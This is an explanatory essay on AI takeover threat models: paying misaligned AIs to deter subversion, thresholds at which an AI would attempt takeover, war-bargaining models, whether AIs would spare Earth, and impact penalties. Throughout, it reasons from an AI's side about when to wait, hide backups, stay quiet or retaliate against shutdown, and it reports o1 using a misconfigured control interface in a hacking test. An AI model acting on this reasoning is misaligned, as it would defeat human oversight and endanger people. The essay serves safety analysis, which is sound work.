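Writing for Redwood Research, Mallen proposes that developers satisfy an AI's wants when doing so is easy, such as by giving it a high score for its work, as long as nobody catches it undermining human control. He compares these wants to hunger. Most people would lie or steal to avoid starving, but hunger causes little trouble where everyone can get food honestly.

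An AI that wants high scores is in a similar position. If developers give it low scores whenever they catch it cheating, they may only teach it to cheat in ways they can't catch. If they guarantee it high scores unless they catch it subverting them, it has much more to lose by misbehaving. Any genuine wish to help would then influence its behavior more.

Mallen suggests finding the right offer by running experiments on the kinds of tasks the AI will do. The developers decide what the AI will get if they catch it misbehaving, such as an average score. Then they look for an offer that the AI values exactly as much as a gamble with a 99 percent chance of getting whatever it wants most that is easy to provide, and a 1 percent chance of getting only the average score. They have to honor the AI's choices so that it has a reason to choose truthfully, and repeat the test on different kinds of tasks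 because the AI may want different things when it writes code and when it chats.

Suppose that the average score is worth 0 to the AI and the best outcome that takes few resources is worth 1, which makes the payment worth 0.99. If all the AI's unintended wants can be met with few resources, takeover can't give it more than 1, so it should attempt one only if its chance of success is above 0.99 times its confidence that developers will pay. For an AI that is 90 percent confident, that threshold is about 89 percent.

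However, an AI might treat an artificial lottery differently from uncertainty about its own abilities, and an overconfident AI could attempt a takeover that is likely to fail. The test also works only for wants that developers can satisfy separately in each task. If an AI wants developers to keep a permanent copy of it, they can't honestly offer a different outcome in each task, because they will either keep the copy or not.

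Mallen tried a version of the test on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. He showed it a draft of the proposal and asked it to explain the role of the Stamp Act in the American Revolution. He also offered it a choice between a $50 donation to charity, plus $5 for a good answer, and a 90 percent chance of getting whatever cheap thing it wanted most. In one conversation, it reluctantly chose the donation and said it wasn't confident that it had stable preferences, but Mallen had mistakenly made the donation at least as good as the gamble. In the other conversation, where he corrected this, the model denied having hidden wants and refused to choose. It answered the history question both times.

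The trial never reached the method's central step, which is to find a payment that the model values as much as the gamble. A summary of the model's reasoning in the second conversation included a denial that it was a secret reward-seeker, and Mallen suspects that the model saw such motives as unwelcome. Two conversations can't show whether a model has no wants that are easy to satisfy or is unwilling to admit to them.

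Mallen does not expect the method to work for every AI. Some may have ambitious goals that no small payment can satisfy. Others may not believe the promise, since developers control almost everything an AI sees and could have planted its beliefs about past payments. Developers might also stop paying once they no longer needed the AI's trust. An AI vastly more powerful than humanity might be confident enough of success to take control no matter how well people had treated it.

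He therefore sees the method as most useful for early AIs that can't yet overpower their developers but could help with safety research that people find hard to check. Even with these AIs, a satisfied AI might become lazy and give up after its code failed a few tests. More training could restore its effort, but might also make what it was given before seem too small.

### As the odds improve

Payments and profitable trade raise the threshold, but an AI that keeps becoming more capable may eventually pass it. The paperclip AI passes its threshold almost immediately, the logarithmic AI when it becomes a clear favorite to win, and the nearly satiable AI only when it is almost certain to win. Once success is certain, risk aversion makes no difference, so any AI that prefers what it would have after a takeover to what it has in peacetime should take over.

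Capability can also change the threshold. A more capable AI may be better at hiding backups, which lowers the threshold, and better at earning money lawfully, which raises it. Humans can change this calculation too, for example by preparing to strike first.

An AI need not act as soon as it passes its threshold. If the paperclip AI has a 30 percent chance of success today and expects a 90 percent chance in five years, it should wait. A reader of Forethought's newsletter worried that if AIs are made cautious, they might rebel only when nobody could stop them, so people would lose the warning that an early, failed attempt would give. The reply was that an AI could give a similar warning, without the damage, if it were paid to reveal that it was misaligned. A risk-averse AI might accept such a deal, but the paperclip AI would do better to stay quiet and wait.

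Thornley and MacAskill accept that small payments won't restrain an AI that is nearly certain to win. They hope to make deals with less powerful AIs first, including earlier versions of the same AI partway through training, and to use those AIs' work to align the more powerful ones. This works only if the less powerful AIs do useful safety work while they still trust the promise of payment more than their chances in a rebellion.

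As an AI's chance of a successful takeover rises, the risk of failure deters it longest if it can get nearly everything it wants peacefully and has no open-ended goals that gaining more would serve. Even then, the chance of success at which it should attempt a takeover can't be higher than its confidence that it will keep what it has peacefully. For example, an AI might want only to run one server and be 95 percent sure that people will leave the server on. If taking over would make the server completely safe, the AI should attempt it once its chance of success is above 95 percent. An AI that objects strongly enough to the killing or deception a takeover would involve should refuse even when it is certain to win.

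## Can humans and AIs keep the peace when each could attack?

The takeover threshold describes an AI deciding alone, but humans can make offers, break promises, or shut the AI down before it acts. Each side has to guess what the other will do, which can lead to a war that both would rather avoid.

### Why wars happen even though they are wasteful

Political scientists face the same puzzle about countries. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) pointed out that because both sides always lose something by fighting, both would be better off reaching the same settlement without it.

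Suppose an AI and humanity disagree about who should control the world's resources, which have a total value of 1. In a war, the AI would have a 0.7 probability of winning everything, and each side would lose 0.1 from the fighting, whoever won. The AI therefore expects 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from a war, and humans expect 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Any split that gives the AI between 0.6 and 0.8 is better for both of them than fighting. The width of this *bargaining range* is the sum of the two sides' losses from fighting. If either side dislikes gambling, the range is wider.

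The AI would probably win a war, and this peace deal would reflect that, so the AI would get most of the world's resources rather than keep a small footprint.

Fearon gives two main reasons why rational opponents might miss such a deal. They may have private information and a reason to lie about it, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep the agreement. He also considers stakes that nobody can divide, such as a throne, but thinks opponents could usually draw lots or trade something else. Powell (2006) argues that even these cases are really problems of trust.

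Suppose humans think the AI has only a 0.4 chance of winning, but the AI knows its chance is 0.7. Humans will insist on at least 0.5 and the AI on at least 0.6, which adds up to 1.1, more than there is to share. The AI could try to correct the mistake, but a weak AI would also claim to be strong. The AI might also lose some of its strength by proving it. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Fearon writes, Japan knew much more than Russia about how well the Japanese army could fight, but explaining how it planned to win could have ruined the plan.

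In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that such mistakes are especially likely between humans and AIs because AIs' capabilities are hard to measure, their internal workings are hard to interpret, and they analyze information differently from humans.

### What if the AI will be stronger next year?

Now suppose everyone agrees that the AI has a 0.7 chance of winning a war this year and will have a 0.95 chance next year. Humans would expect 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 from fighting this year. Next year they would expect 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05, which is worse than getting nothing, so they would do better to give in even if the AI demanded everything.

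The AI could promise humans a permanent share of 0.3. Both sides would prefer this to fighting now, but next year the AI could expect 0.85 from a war, more than the 0.7 it would have under the deal. It would then have a reason to demand better terms, and no court could stop it. The AI could instead let humans have everything this year. But if each year counts 5 percent less than the one before, this year makes up only 5 percent of the total value, so the offer is worth 0.05 to humans, much less than 0.2.

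In Fearon's model, the growing power makes demands and the other side can only accept or fight. If we measure the cost of war as a share of everything at stake, the weakening side should fight now when

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the AI's chances of winning this year and next, c is the cost of war to humans, and δ is the weight of next year relative to this one. With p₁ = 0.7, c = 0.1 and δ = 0.95, humans should fight now if the AI's chance will rise above about 0.74 next year. This holds even if they never expect the AI to attack, because they fear the peace terms they would have to accept later.

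A growing power can sometimes avoid this by giving up some of its future strength. A small footprint could therefore help keep the peace, if it limits what the AI will be able to do and people can verify that limit. Capping hardware would only partly solve the problem, since better algorithms would make the same machines more capable. Goldstein, who worries about sudden jumps in AI capabilities, proposes measuring them better and capping their improvement.

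An advantage from striking first can also prevent a deal, even if neither side is growing stronger. Suppose the AI would win with a probability of 0.85 if it struck first and 0.55 if humans did. To refrain from striking, the AI would need a share of at least 0.75 and humans would need at least 0.35, which together exceed the whole. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both prefer peace to a gunfight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Expecting to meet again doesn't solve their problem, because whoever trusts the other first may be killed before then. Fearon doubts that countries often face a case this extreme. He thinks the advantage of striking first more often makes war likelier by narrowing the range of deals that would keep the peace.

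*War Is in the Error Term* argues that these conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining why a particular war happened to explaining why a coin came up heads.

### A game in which both sides attack

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) models humans and a misaligned AI as two sides that can each attack the other or leave it alone. The advantage of striking first is central to the model.

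| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for the AI whatever humans do, and the same is true for humans. So both attack and get 1,000 each, though they would have got 3,000 each if both had held back. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player's best move leads to a result worse for both than if they had cooperated.

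An attack by humans includes shutting the AI down, retraining it, or keeping it under total control, all of which the law currently allows its owner to do. A company whose AI shares 40 percent of its goals would gladly replace it with one that shares 80 percent. The company would benefit, but the AI might retaliate against anyone likely to side with the company. Threatening the AI with punishment wouldn't deter it, because it already expects to be shut down.

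The model depends on the order of the payoffs, not their exact values. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games could describe the situation, and say they chose the prisoner's dilemma because it is widely used and the hardest to escape. If a lone attacker got 2,900 instead of 5,000, neither side would gain by attacking a peaceful opponent. An AI that could get nearly everything it wanted from one server might well have payoffs like that. The prisoner's dilemma fits an AI that has a lot to gain from other people's resources, or that can't expect humans to leave it alone.

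### Why a right not to be deleted changes little

Suppose the law forbids people from deleting an AI or changing its goals, but still lets them make the AI work for them. Salib and Goldstein assign a payoff of 1,500 to an AI that obeys and 3,500 to the humans who exploit it. If humans are going to exploit the AI anyway, it does better by obeying than by fighting, which would get it 1,000. Humans also do better by exploiting the AI than by leaving it alone, which would get them 3,000.

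This peace depends on the exact payoffs. If a lone attacker got 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give the AI more than 1,000 to make it obey. That would leave them with less than 2,999, so they would rather leave the AI alone, and then it would attack. The peace also requires humans to keep exploiting the AI, because if they became kinder and left it alone, it could get 5,000 by attacking.

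The AI would not have much reason to trust the law either. Every protection requires humans to give something up, so they will be tempted to revoke it. If they expect the AI to become stronger, they also have the same reason to strike early as in the bargaining example.

### How trade is meant to keep the peace

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the private-law rights to make contracts, own property, and sue people who harm them, as corporations already can. Without property rights, anyone could seize what an AI earned. Without the right to sue, people could threaten to destroy the AI unless it accepted their terms.

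A contract not to go to war would be useless, since the winner could destroy the courts. But courts can enforce ordinary deals, such as trading a vaccine design for computing time. In the model, each completed deal gives each side 3 units, and they can keep making deals as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 deals, each side has gained 5,001 units, more than it could have gained by attacking.

Attacking is then no longer always the best move. Each side should trade if it expects the other to trade, and attack if it expects an attack. If long-term trade is worth 10,000 to the AI, it should trade when it thinks there is more than a one-in-six chance that humans will do the same. If trade is worth only 5,001, it needs to be 99.9 percent sure. Salib and Goldstein expect trade to be worth far more than war. They want people to grant the rights early, while doing so still means giving up some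 control over weak AIs, because that sacrifice would be more convincing than a promise.

They also cite evidence that trade promotes peace between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded have had less religious conflict. In an experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But most of these people had broadly similar abilities and couldn't simply replace one another.

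### Would trade be worth enough?

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just mean more deals were needed. But discounted payments can add up to a limited total, however many deals there are. If each deal counts for a fraction δ of the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. The AI could discount the future by about 20 percent a year and still prefer trade if deals were daily, but by only 0.06 percent if they were yearly. The argument therefore depends on deals being frequent or very valuable.

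The model also assumes that victory brings a one-time gain while trade keeps bringing new ones, but a winner could use what it captured to produce more. In the original game, a lone attacker gets 2,000 units more than it would have in peace. If this grew by more than 0.15 percent in the time it takes to make one deal, the winner would gain over 3 units in that time, and the gains from trade would never catch up. Trade is better for the AI only if humans produce more for it by working with it than it could produce with their resources.

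Peace between humans and AIs depends largely on whether human labor stays worth buying. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She instead hires an accountant who takes an hour and charges $300, because doing the taxes herself would mean losing $500 of legal work. Similarly, an AI that is better than people at everything might still pay them to look after its servers if it had more valuable uses for its own computing time.

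The argument works best if the AI is short of chips, because people don't need AI chips to live. If it is short of energy, people are in danger because they need energy too. A human body uses roughly 100 watts. At the estimated limit for ordinary silicon chips, 100 watts could run enough computing to match about 470 human brains, using the same rough guess about the brain as before. A robot would need more energy to do physical work, but the comparison shows how an efficient AI could come to see feeding its workers as a waste. Salib and Goldstein accept that such an AI would have a strong incentive to take the power supply and let people starve.

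They therefore confine their argument to moderately powerful AIs, a broad group centered on roughly human ability. People can control weaker AIs without making deals. An AI that could win at almost no risk and had no use for human labor would have no reason to make deals, though it might still spare humans for reasons other than trade.

A moderately powerful AI could also use its earnings to become too powerful to need trade. Salib and Goldstein would forbid AIs from improving or copying themselves without oversight, require them to disclose how they use computing power, and invest in human defenses. Even an off switch that works only some of the time would make an attack riskier for an AI. These measures might keep the balance for a while, but they require people to supervise AIs that are getting richer and more capable. Humans would also have more to gain by confiscating the AIs' wealth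 as it grew. Salib and Goldstein reply that governments rarely tax foreign companies into ruin, even though those companies can't vote, because doing so would destroy the benefits of trade.

### What a small footprint can tell us

While an AI is weak, it has good reason to stay small whatever it wants. A peaceful AI stays small because it has enough, and a hostile but patient one because it would probably lose a fight. If people start out thinking the two are equally likely, and both would certainly behave well for ten years, ten years of good behavior leaves the odds at 50–50. If the patient AI had a 5 percent chance of giving itself away each year, ten quiet years would raise the probability that the AI is peaceful to about 63 percent. Good behavior is stronger evidence that an AI isn't hostile and rash, because a rash one would probably have tried something by then.

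An AI's behavior is better evidence of peaceful goals when an AI with hostile goals would lose more by behaving the same way. Staying small is weak evidence, because an AI waiting for a better time to take over loses little by not expanding when expansion would be a mistake anyway. Passing up a safe opportunity to take over would be much stronger evidence, but people would be depending on the AI's restraint while they gathered it. The AI could instead accept limits that would still hold once it was stronger. This would be evidence of peaceful goals because a peaceful AI would lose little by accepting them, while an AI waiting to take over would lose its chance. The reasoning holds only if neither kind of AI expects to escape the limits later.

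People would also need to be able to check the AI's commitments. *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, suggests that interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, might help. Salib and Goldstein oppose broad privacy rights for AIs partly because war is more likely when each side is unsure how strong the other is.

A small footprint can add to that uncertainty. People can count data centers and power stations more easily than they can tell how much an AI can do with each machine. They may assume that a small AI is weak and offer it too little, or assume that it is secretly strong and attack it when it would have been content to stay small.

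### The fear of a rival AI

Even if humans could not threaten an AI themselves, they might build a rival that could. If there were a 2 percent chance each year that people would create a rival that takes everything the AI has, the risk over 30 years would be about 45 percent. An AI that wanted only one server would have nearly as much reason to worry as one that wanted a galaxy, because the rival might take the server too.

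As with other kinds of defense, an AI with this motive would need control more than energy or land. It might try to restrict chip production or get a veto over new training runs. Protecting the AI from deletion would not remove the motive, because its owners could still build a successor and give the successor nearly all the computers.

But the AI would not have to fight humans to keep a dangerous rival from being built. Most people don't want one either, so the two sides could agree to limit new systems and inspect each other's work. The AI might also expect to bargain with a rival, or to be strong enough to resist it. It has the strongest reason to act against humans when they seem unable to stop building more powerful AIs and it can't trust any agreement to slow down.

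### Can we learn from other species?

Some people expect humans and AIs to coexist because very unequal species often do. Ethiopian wolves walk among herds of gelada monkeys without eating the young, apparently because rodents are easier to catch near the monkeys. People could wipe out many kinds of bees but benefit from their pollination. Divers usually swim away from jellyfish rather than try to exterminate them, and most people ignore plankton. An AI might likewise find people useful, avoid them, or ignore them. Unlike humans and bees, humans and AIs could also negotiate.

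These examples show that a stronger species doesn't always destroy a weaker one, but we can't infer from them how likely an AI is to destroy humans. Most pairs of species hardly compete, so we learn little about two groups that want the same power stations by counting peaceful pairs. We also see only the species that have survived. Bees are safe partly because they would be difficult to replace, whereas a capable AI might easily replace human workers. Greater ability makes it easier for an AI both to avoid people and to attack them, but not necessarily by the same amount. An AI that no longer feared retaliation would have lost one of its main reasons to keep away from people.

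Coexistence can also be bad for the weaker side. Some pets live comfortably under human control, but people who lived that way under an AI would have lost control of their future. Mosquitoes survive alongside humans, who still kill huge numbers of them. Even being able to negotiate might not save the weaker side. According to a remark on the web page introducing Goldstein's paper, ants trying to survive alongside people would have much bigger worries than how to bargain with them. Being ignored doesn't protect the weaker side either. People have driven rainforest species to extinction without any hostility, because they wanted the land.

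## Would an AI leave Earth alone because space is large?

Humans might fare better than the rainforest species if an AI had little use for Earth. Several writers expect that it would have little use for Earth, because nearly all the energy and matter it could use is beyond Earth.

### The case for going elsewhere

The Earth intercepts very little of the Sun's light. Its radius r is 6,371 kilometers and its distance d from the Sun is about 150 million kilometers, so its share is

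πr²/(4πd²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about one part in 2.2 billion. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) puts the Sun's output at 3.85 × 10²⁶ watts and humanity's power use in 2019 at 18.35 trillion watts. An AI could use a billion times as much power as humanity and still take only about one part in 21,000 of the Sun's output.

In *Falling Walls*, an essay for Scientific American (2017), the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber argues that most AIs will be more interested in the asteroid belt and the galaxy than in our thin layer of living things, because space is hostile to humans but suits robots. He repeated the prediction in *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The physicist Frank Tipler is just as confident in *AI's Will Save Us All* (2015), predicting that AIs will "leave the Earth, and never look back". He compares this to most people leaving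 the East African Rift Valley, though millions of people still live there.

The Moon and asteroids have practical advantages too. In a prediction collected by Elon University, a writer named Platt expects robots to move some of their work to the asteroid belt, where minerals are abundant and there are no rules about pollution or noise. A forum post, *AI and Planet Earth are incompatible* (archeon, 2023), recommends the Moon because it has no water, weather or people and its gravity is much weaker. Escaping Earth's gravity takes about 22 times as much energy per kilogram as escaping the Moon's. One reader replied that the Moon's extreme temperature swings are bad for silicon.

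The argument is much stronger for energy than for solid matter. The asteroids together have less than a thousandth of the Earth's mass, and the Earth contains about half of all the rock and metal in the inner solar system. An AI might well start with the Moon, but if it wanted as much building material as possible, it would eventually have a reason to take material from the Earth too.

### A small cost is still a cost

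Yudkowsky replies to this argument in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He imagines a superintelligence enclosing the Sun in a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of solar collectors. Leaving a hole for the Earth's sunlight would mean giving up 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the energy it could collect. The same fraction of the businessman Bernard Arnault's fortune, then about $170 billion, is $77. Arnault won't send you $77 just because he can easily afford to, though he might spend it on something he wanted. Likewise, the size of the solar system makes it easy for an AI to spare the Earth but doesn't give it a reason to.

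A real hole would have to be larger than this figure suggests, because the Sun is a disk and not a point. A swarm at Mercury's distance would need an opening of about 14 millionths of its area to let all of the Earth's usual sunlight through, and the opening would have to follow the Earth around its orbit. The same share of Arnault's fortune is about $2.3 million. More collectors farther out could catch the light that missed the Earth, which would bring the loss back down toward the equivalent of $77. Either loss is tiny, but an AI that cared nothing for life on Earth would still have no reason to accept it.

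The reply assumes that some superintelligence would want all the sunlight, but each might be content with a few gigawatts. Yudkowsky answers that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. He also cites a hacking test in which OpenAI's o1 had to retrieve a secret string from a program that had failed to start. The model found a misconfigured control interface on the machine running the test and used it to start a new copy of the program that printed the string. The test is good evidence that training on hard problems makes models persistent, but much weaker evidence that they will want unlimited resources, since o1 was doing a task people had given it. The argument about the company is stronger, because customers pay for AIs that get a lot done.

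### Could humans buy their sunlight?

People sometimes answer that humans could trade for the sunlight because of comparative advantage, the rule by which the lawyer in the previous section gained by hiring a slower accountant. Yudkowsky accepts the rule and illustrates it with two countries. Freedonia needs 6 hours of labor to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia makes 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45, so both gain even though Freedonia makes both goods faster.

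But the rule compares trading with leaving each other alone, and a stronger country could also take what it wants. If trade saves Freedonia one hour and seizing Sylvania's land would save it two, comparative advantage gives it no reason to trade instead. A superintelligence would face the same choice over the Earth's sunlight, and could probably make far more with that sunlight than humans could offer in trade.

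The arithmetic also depends on the workers surviving however little they earn. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but many horses' work no longer paid for their hay, and owners sent some to glue factories.

### Why not take both?

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's coauthor, objects that an AI doesn't have to choose between the Earth and the rest of space. An indifferent AI would harvest the biosphere if doing so yielded more energy than it used, however much more energy there was in the Sun. From memory, Soares estimates that burning a square meter of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight on the same area.

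If that held everywhere on the planet, the biosphere would contain enough energy to supply humanity for about 260 years, but the Sun puts out that much in less than a thousandth of a second. The biosphere would therefore be worth almost nothing to an AI that already had a Dyson sphere. It could be worth a lot to one that was just starting, and an AI built by humans would start on Earth. Soares says the extra energy could speed up its early work, letting it reach some galaxies before the expansion of the universe carried them too far away. He adds that an AI might also kill people to stop them from building a rival.

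The Earth's gravity would not protect it for long either. Pulling the whole planet apart would take about as much energy as the Sun puts out in a week.

### Heat and shade

An AI could also make the Earth uninhabitable as a side effect of its industry. On the podcast The Great Simplification (2025), Soares says that an AI could achieve most objectives better in a transformed world, and that humans couldn't survive most of those transformations.

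Waste heat is a good example, because nearly all the power that machines use ends up as heat. The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight and must radiate the same amount back to space. Its temperature rises with the fourth root of the power it radiates. If reactors, or collectors in space beaming power down, added a sixth to that power, the Earth would warm by about 10°C, ignoring changes in cloud and ice. The added power would be about 1,100 times what people use now. Reaching that level would take about 700 years if power use grew by 1 percent a year, but about ten years if industry doubled every year. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) likewise estimates that 1 percent growth makes an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within about 1,000 years.

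Moving industry into space avoids this problem but can create others. A complete swarm inside the Earth's orbit would leave the planet dark and frozen, and even one outside it would send some heat back. Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, finds that life on Earth could survive a sphere of solar panels only if it lay beyond the Earth's orbit. A partial sphere at 2.13 times the Earth's distance from the Sun could collect 4 percent of the Sun's power and warm the Earth by less than 3°C. It would take 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon, nearly twice the mass of the Moon. An AI could therefore build on an enormous scale and leave the Earth livable, but only if it designed the project to do so.

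### The price of sparing people

In a comment on Soares's essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano says he thinks an AI takeover has roughly a 50 percent chance of killing billions of people, but he objects that Soares never says how much an AI would gain by killing them. Christiano guesses the gain would be between a billionth and a trillionth of the AI's resources. He expects that most of what an AI would lose by keeping the Earth livable would come from a delay to its industrial growth, probably closer to a month than a year.

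As an earlier section mentioned, all stars outside our local group of galaxies will be out of reach in about 100 billion years. If the AI lost them at a steady rate, a month's delay would lose it about one in 1.2 trillion of them. It would lose more early on, so the fraction might be perhaps 20 times higher, which is still well within Christiano's range.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research reaches similar figures in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He also distinguishes between preserving Earth and preserving only its people, whom an AI could move into shelters or upload as digital copies of their minds.

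| What the AI spares | Rough cost to the AI |
|---|---|
| All the sunlight that reaches the Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output |
| 100 watts for each of 8 billion human bodies | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output |
| A livable Earth during industrial expansion | Less than 10⁻⁹ of all the resources it will ever reach |
| Humans as uploads only | About 10⁻¹² of all the resources it will ever reach |

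Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an indifferent AI won't give up even the tiny share of resources it would lose by leaving Earth alone. Christiano answers that when the loss is this small, even a slight wish for humans to survive would outweigh it. A slight wish to harm them would matter just as much. The two sides therefore agree that the loss would be small, but disagree about whether an AI would care about humans at all.

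### Would an AI care even slightly?

Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people would spend far more on all sorts of goals, such as protecting the environment, helping aliens or respecting gods they don't believe in. He expects AIs to form preferences in a similarly messy way, and humans would be a prominent part of their world. An AI might also spare people in a bargain with other powerful beings, such as aliens who would prefer us to survive. Soares finds such bargains implausible, though he doesn't rule them out.

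Soares thinks that making a superintelligence care even slightly about people, in a lasting way, would be almost as hard as aligning it completely. He and Yudkowsky explain why in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the online supplement to their book. An AI's other preferences would distort its concern for us, just as people who love nature might still remove its most painful parasites if they could. Even an AI that simply wanted free people to get what they want could go wrong in many ways. It might grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction, enforce the values of the 2020s forever, or count every animal as a person and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that are the most numerous animals on Earth.

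These examples are a strong reason to doubt that an AI with slight concern for people would give them a good future. They are a weaker reason to expect everyone to die, because the AI keeps people alive in several of the examples. Soares would reply that the AI might replace us with an edited version of humanity, which he counts as killing us.

"Slight concern" can also mean either valuing human survival as much as a fixed amount of resources or setting aside a fixed share of resources for humans, and the difference matters more the more an AI stands to gain. Suppose an AI values resources linearly and values human survival as much as the resources of one star. It would leave a hole in its swarm, because it would lose less than a billionth of a star's resources by doing so. But if it expects to reach 760 million galaxies with 100 billion stars each, it would refuse a delay that lost it even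 a trillionth of the total, the lowest figure in Christiano's range, because that is 76 million stars. An AI that set aside a fixed share of whatever it had for humans, even a billionth, would accept that delay.

Greenblatt thinks it about 85 percent likely that AIs that took over would have at least some motivation to keep people alive, and about 20 percent likely that a slight motivation would fail to save them. It could fail if the AI was too impatient to accept a delay, if several AIs were racing each other to expand, or if the AI never got around to acting on such a minor wish. Including other causes of death, he estimates that a takeover would kill about half of all people on average and have about a 25 percent chance of causing extinction. He calls the subject very speculative, and his numbers are mainly useful for following his reasoning.

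An AI's concern for people would also have to outweigh any advantage of killing them in a conflict, not just the resources lost by sparing them. Christiano thinks the most likely route to extinction after a takeover is a war between AIs, in which a few days' head start could win one of them a much larger share. Killing people might also be the easiest way for a fairly weak AI to win control. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin doubts that industrial growth would kill humans while they did nothing, because he thinks they would fight back. He expects a takeover to cause either relatively few deaths or outright extinction. The fact that sparing humans takes few resources is therefore most reassuring if an AI has already won and has no serious rivals.

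### Would humans be worth keeping?

An AI that didn't care about people might still find them useful. At first, it would need them to run power stations and repair its hardware. AI Impacts, a research group, suggests that an AI that killed all humans might doom itself, which would matter to any AI with long-term goals. The AI would have this reason to spare people only until robots could do the work.

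Information might be a more lasting reason for an AI to leave Earth alone. Most of the nearby universe is rock and gas, whereas human civilization is full of patterns that an AI hasn't seen before. A simulation can work out what follows from things the AI already knows, but real people could surprise the AI. Interfering with them would spoil the data, so an AI might prefer not to. Schmidhuber expects some AIs to stay fascinated with life, at least until they fully understand it.

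But an AI would have less to learn from people as it learned more, and it wouldn't need to study everyone. A random sample of 10,000 people is enough to estimate the share of a population that holds a given opinion to within about one percentage point. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI interested in its own history could make do with preserved brains or digital records.

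*Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* makes a broader objection. An AI that valued truth or curiosity could probably use our matter and energy to build something that served those values better than we do. Even if it needed humans, it might not want the ones alive today or let them live freely. Chickens are still the best way to get eggs, but farmers have bred hens that lay faster and often keep them in terrible conditions.

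Sparing people would take a billionth of the AI's resources, so their information would only have to be worth more than whatever else the AI could do with that billionth. That may well be true for the first few years, while the AI is still learning about the world, but it is hard to see why it would stay true for millions of years.

### Alive but not in control

Even if AIs left the Earth alone, they might take everything else. Humans would keep the one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light that reaches Earth, and AIs would control the rest. That would be a takeover even if nobody died. Schmidhuber accepts this outcome. He thinks humans will play no significant role in spreading intelligence through the universe, and tells his readers not to see themselves as the crown of creation.

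*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a future in which humanity survives because it is so easy to keep alive, but never regains control. This still requires AIs to care about us a little, much as people would probably save a civilization of intelligent octopuses if doing so were safe and took almost no effort. The AIs would also have to keep that concern from fading in their successors.

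People's lives under such an arrangement could vary widely. An AI that wanted only to prevent human deaths could boil the oceans and keep everyone in shelters, as Greenblatt notes. A more generous one could leave us the Earth, with better medicine and more wealth than we have now. In either case, the AI would set the limits on what humans could do, and humans could not stop it from changing those limits.

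## How would a penalty on impact work, and where does it fail?

If nothing else makes an AI keep a small footprint or spare people, developers could try adding a penalty on impact to its objective. Even an AI with a badly chosen goal might then leave most things alone, because the penalty for a takeover would outweigh the gain.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wrote this objective as

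U = u − μR

An AI with a penalty on impact maximizes u − μR, where u is its utility from the task, R is its impact, and μ sets how heavily impact counts. The penalty was proposed as an alternative to listing everything the AI must not do. A powerful AI told to filter one person's spam could shut down the internet, and one told to cure a patient's cancer could kill the patient along with the tumor. A rule against one such plan leaves others open, and a more powerful AI has more plans to choose from.

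The penalty works only if u has a maximum. Suppose u counts paperclips, and taking over the world has a penalty of a billion. An AI that could make a trillion paperclips afterward should still take over. If u instead runs from 0 to 1, and doing nothing has no impact and gives a u of 0, then any plan with a penalty above 1 is worse than doing nothing, even if the plan is certain to succeed. Payments and the fear of failure stop restraining an AI once it is sure to win, so a penalty that worked would be especially useful for restraining the most powerful systems.

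### What counts as impact

Armstrong and Levinstein compare the world with the AI to a world in which attempts to switch it on failed. The comparison only makes sense if there is some chance that the AI stays off, so they imagine sending the start signal along a wire through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI predicts the future twice, once assuming that the signal got through and once assuming that it didn't, and the AI's impact is the difference between the two predictions.

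The penalty R uses the AI's predictions because almost anything an AI does could have huge consequences that nobody can foresee. For example, it might serve apricots instead of biscuits to an unpredictable voter, who then changes sides and decides a close election. If the AI can't tell which way the apricots will sway the voter, both of its predictions give each candidate the same chance, so the choice of food adds nothing to R.

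Their first proposal for measuring the difference is to describe the world with millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. If V stands for one complete set of values, then

R = the largest value, over all V, of |P(V if the AI is on) − P(V if the AI is off)|

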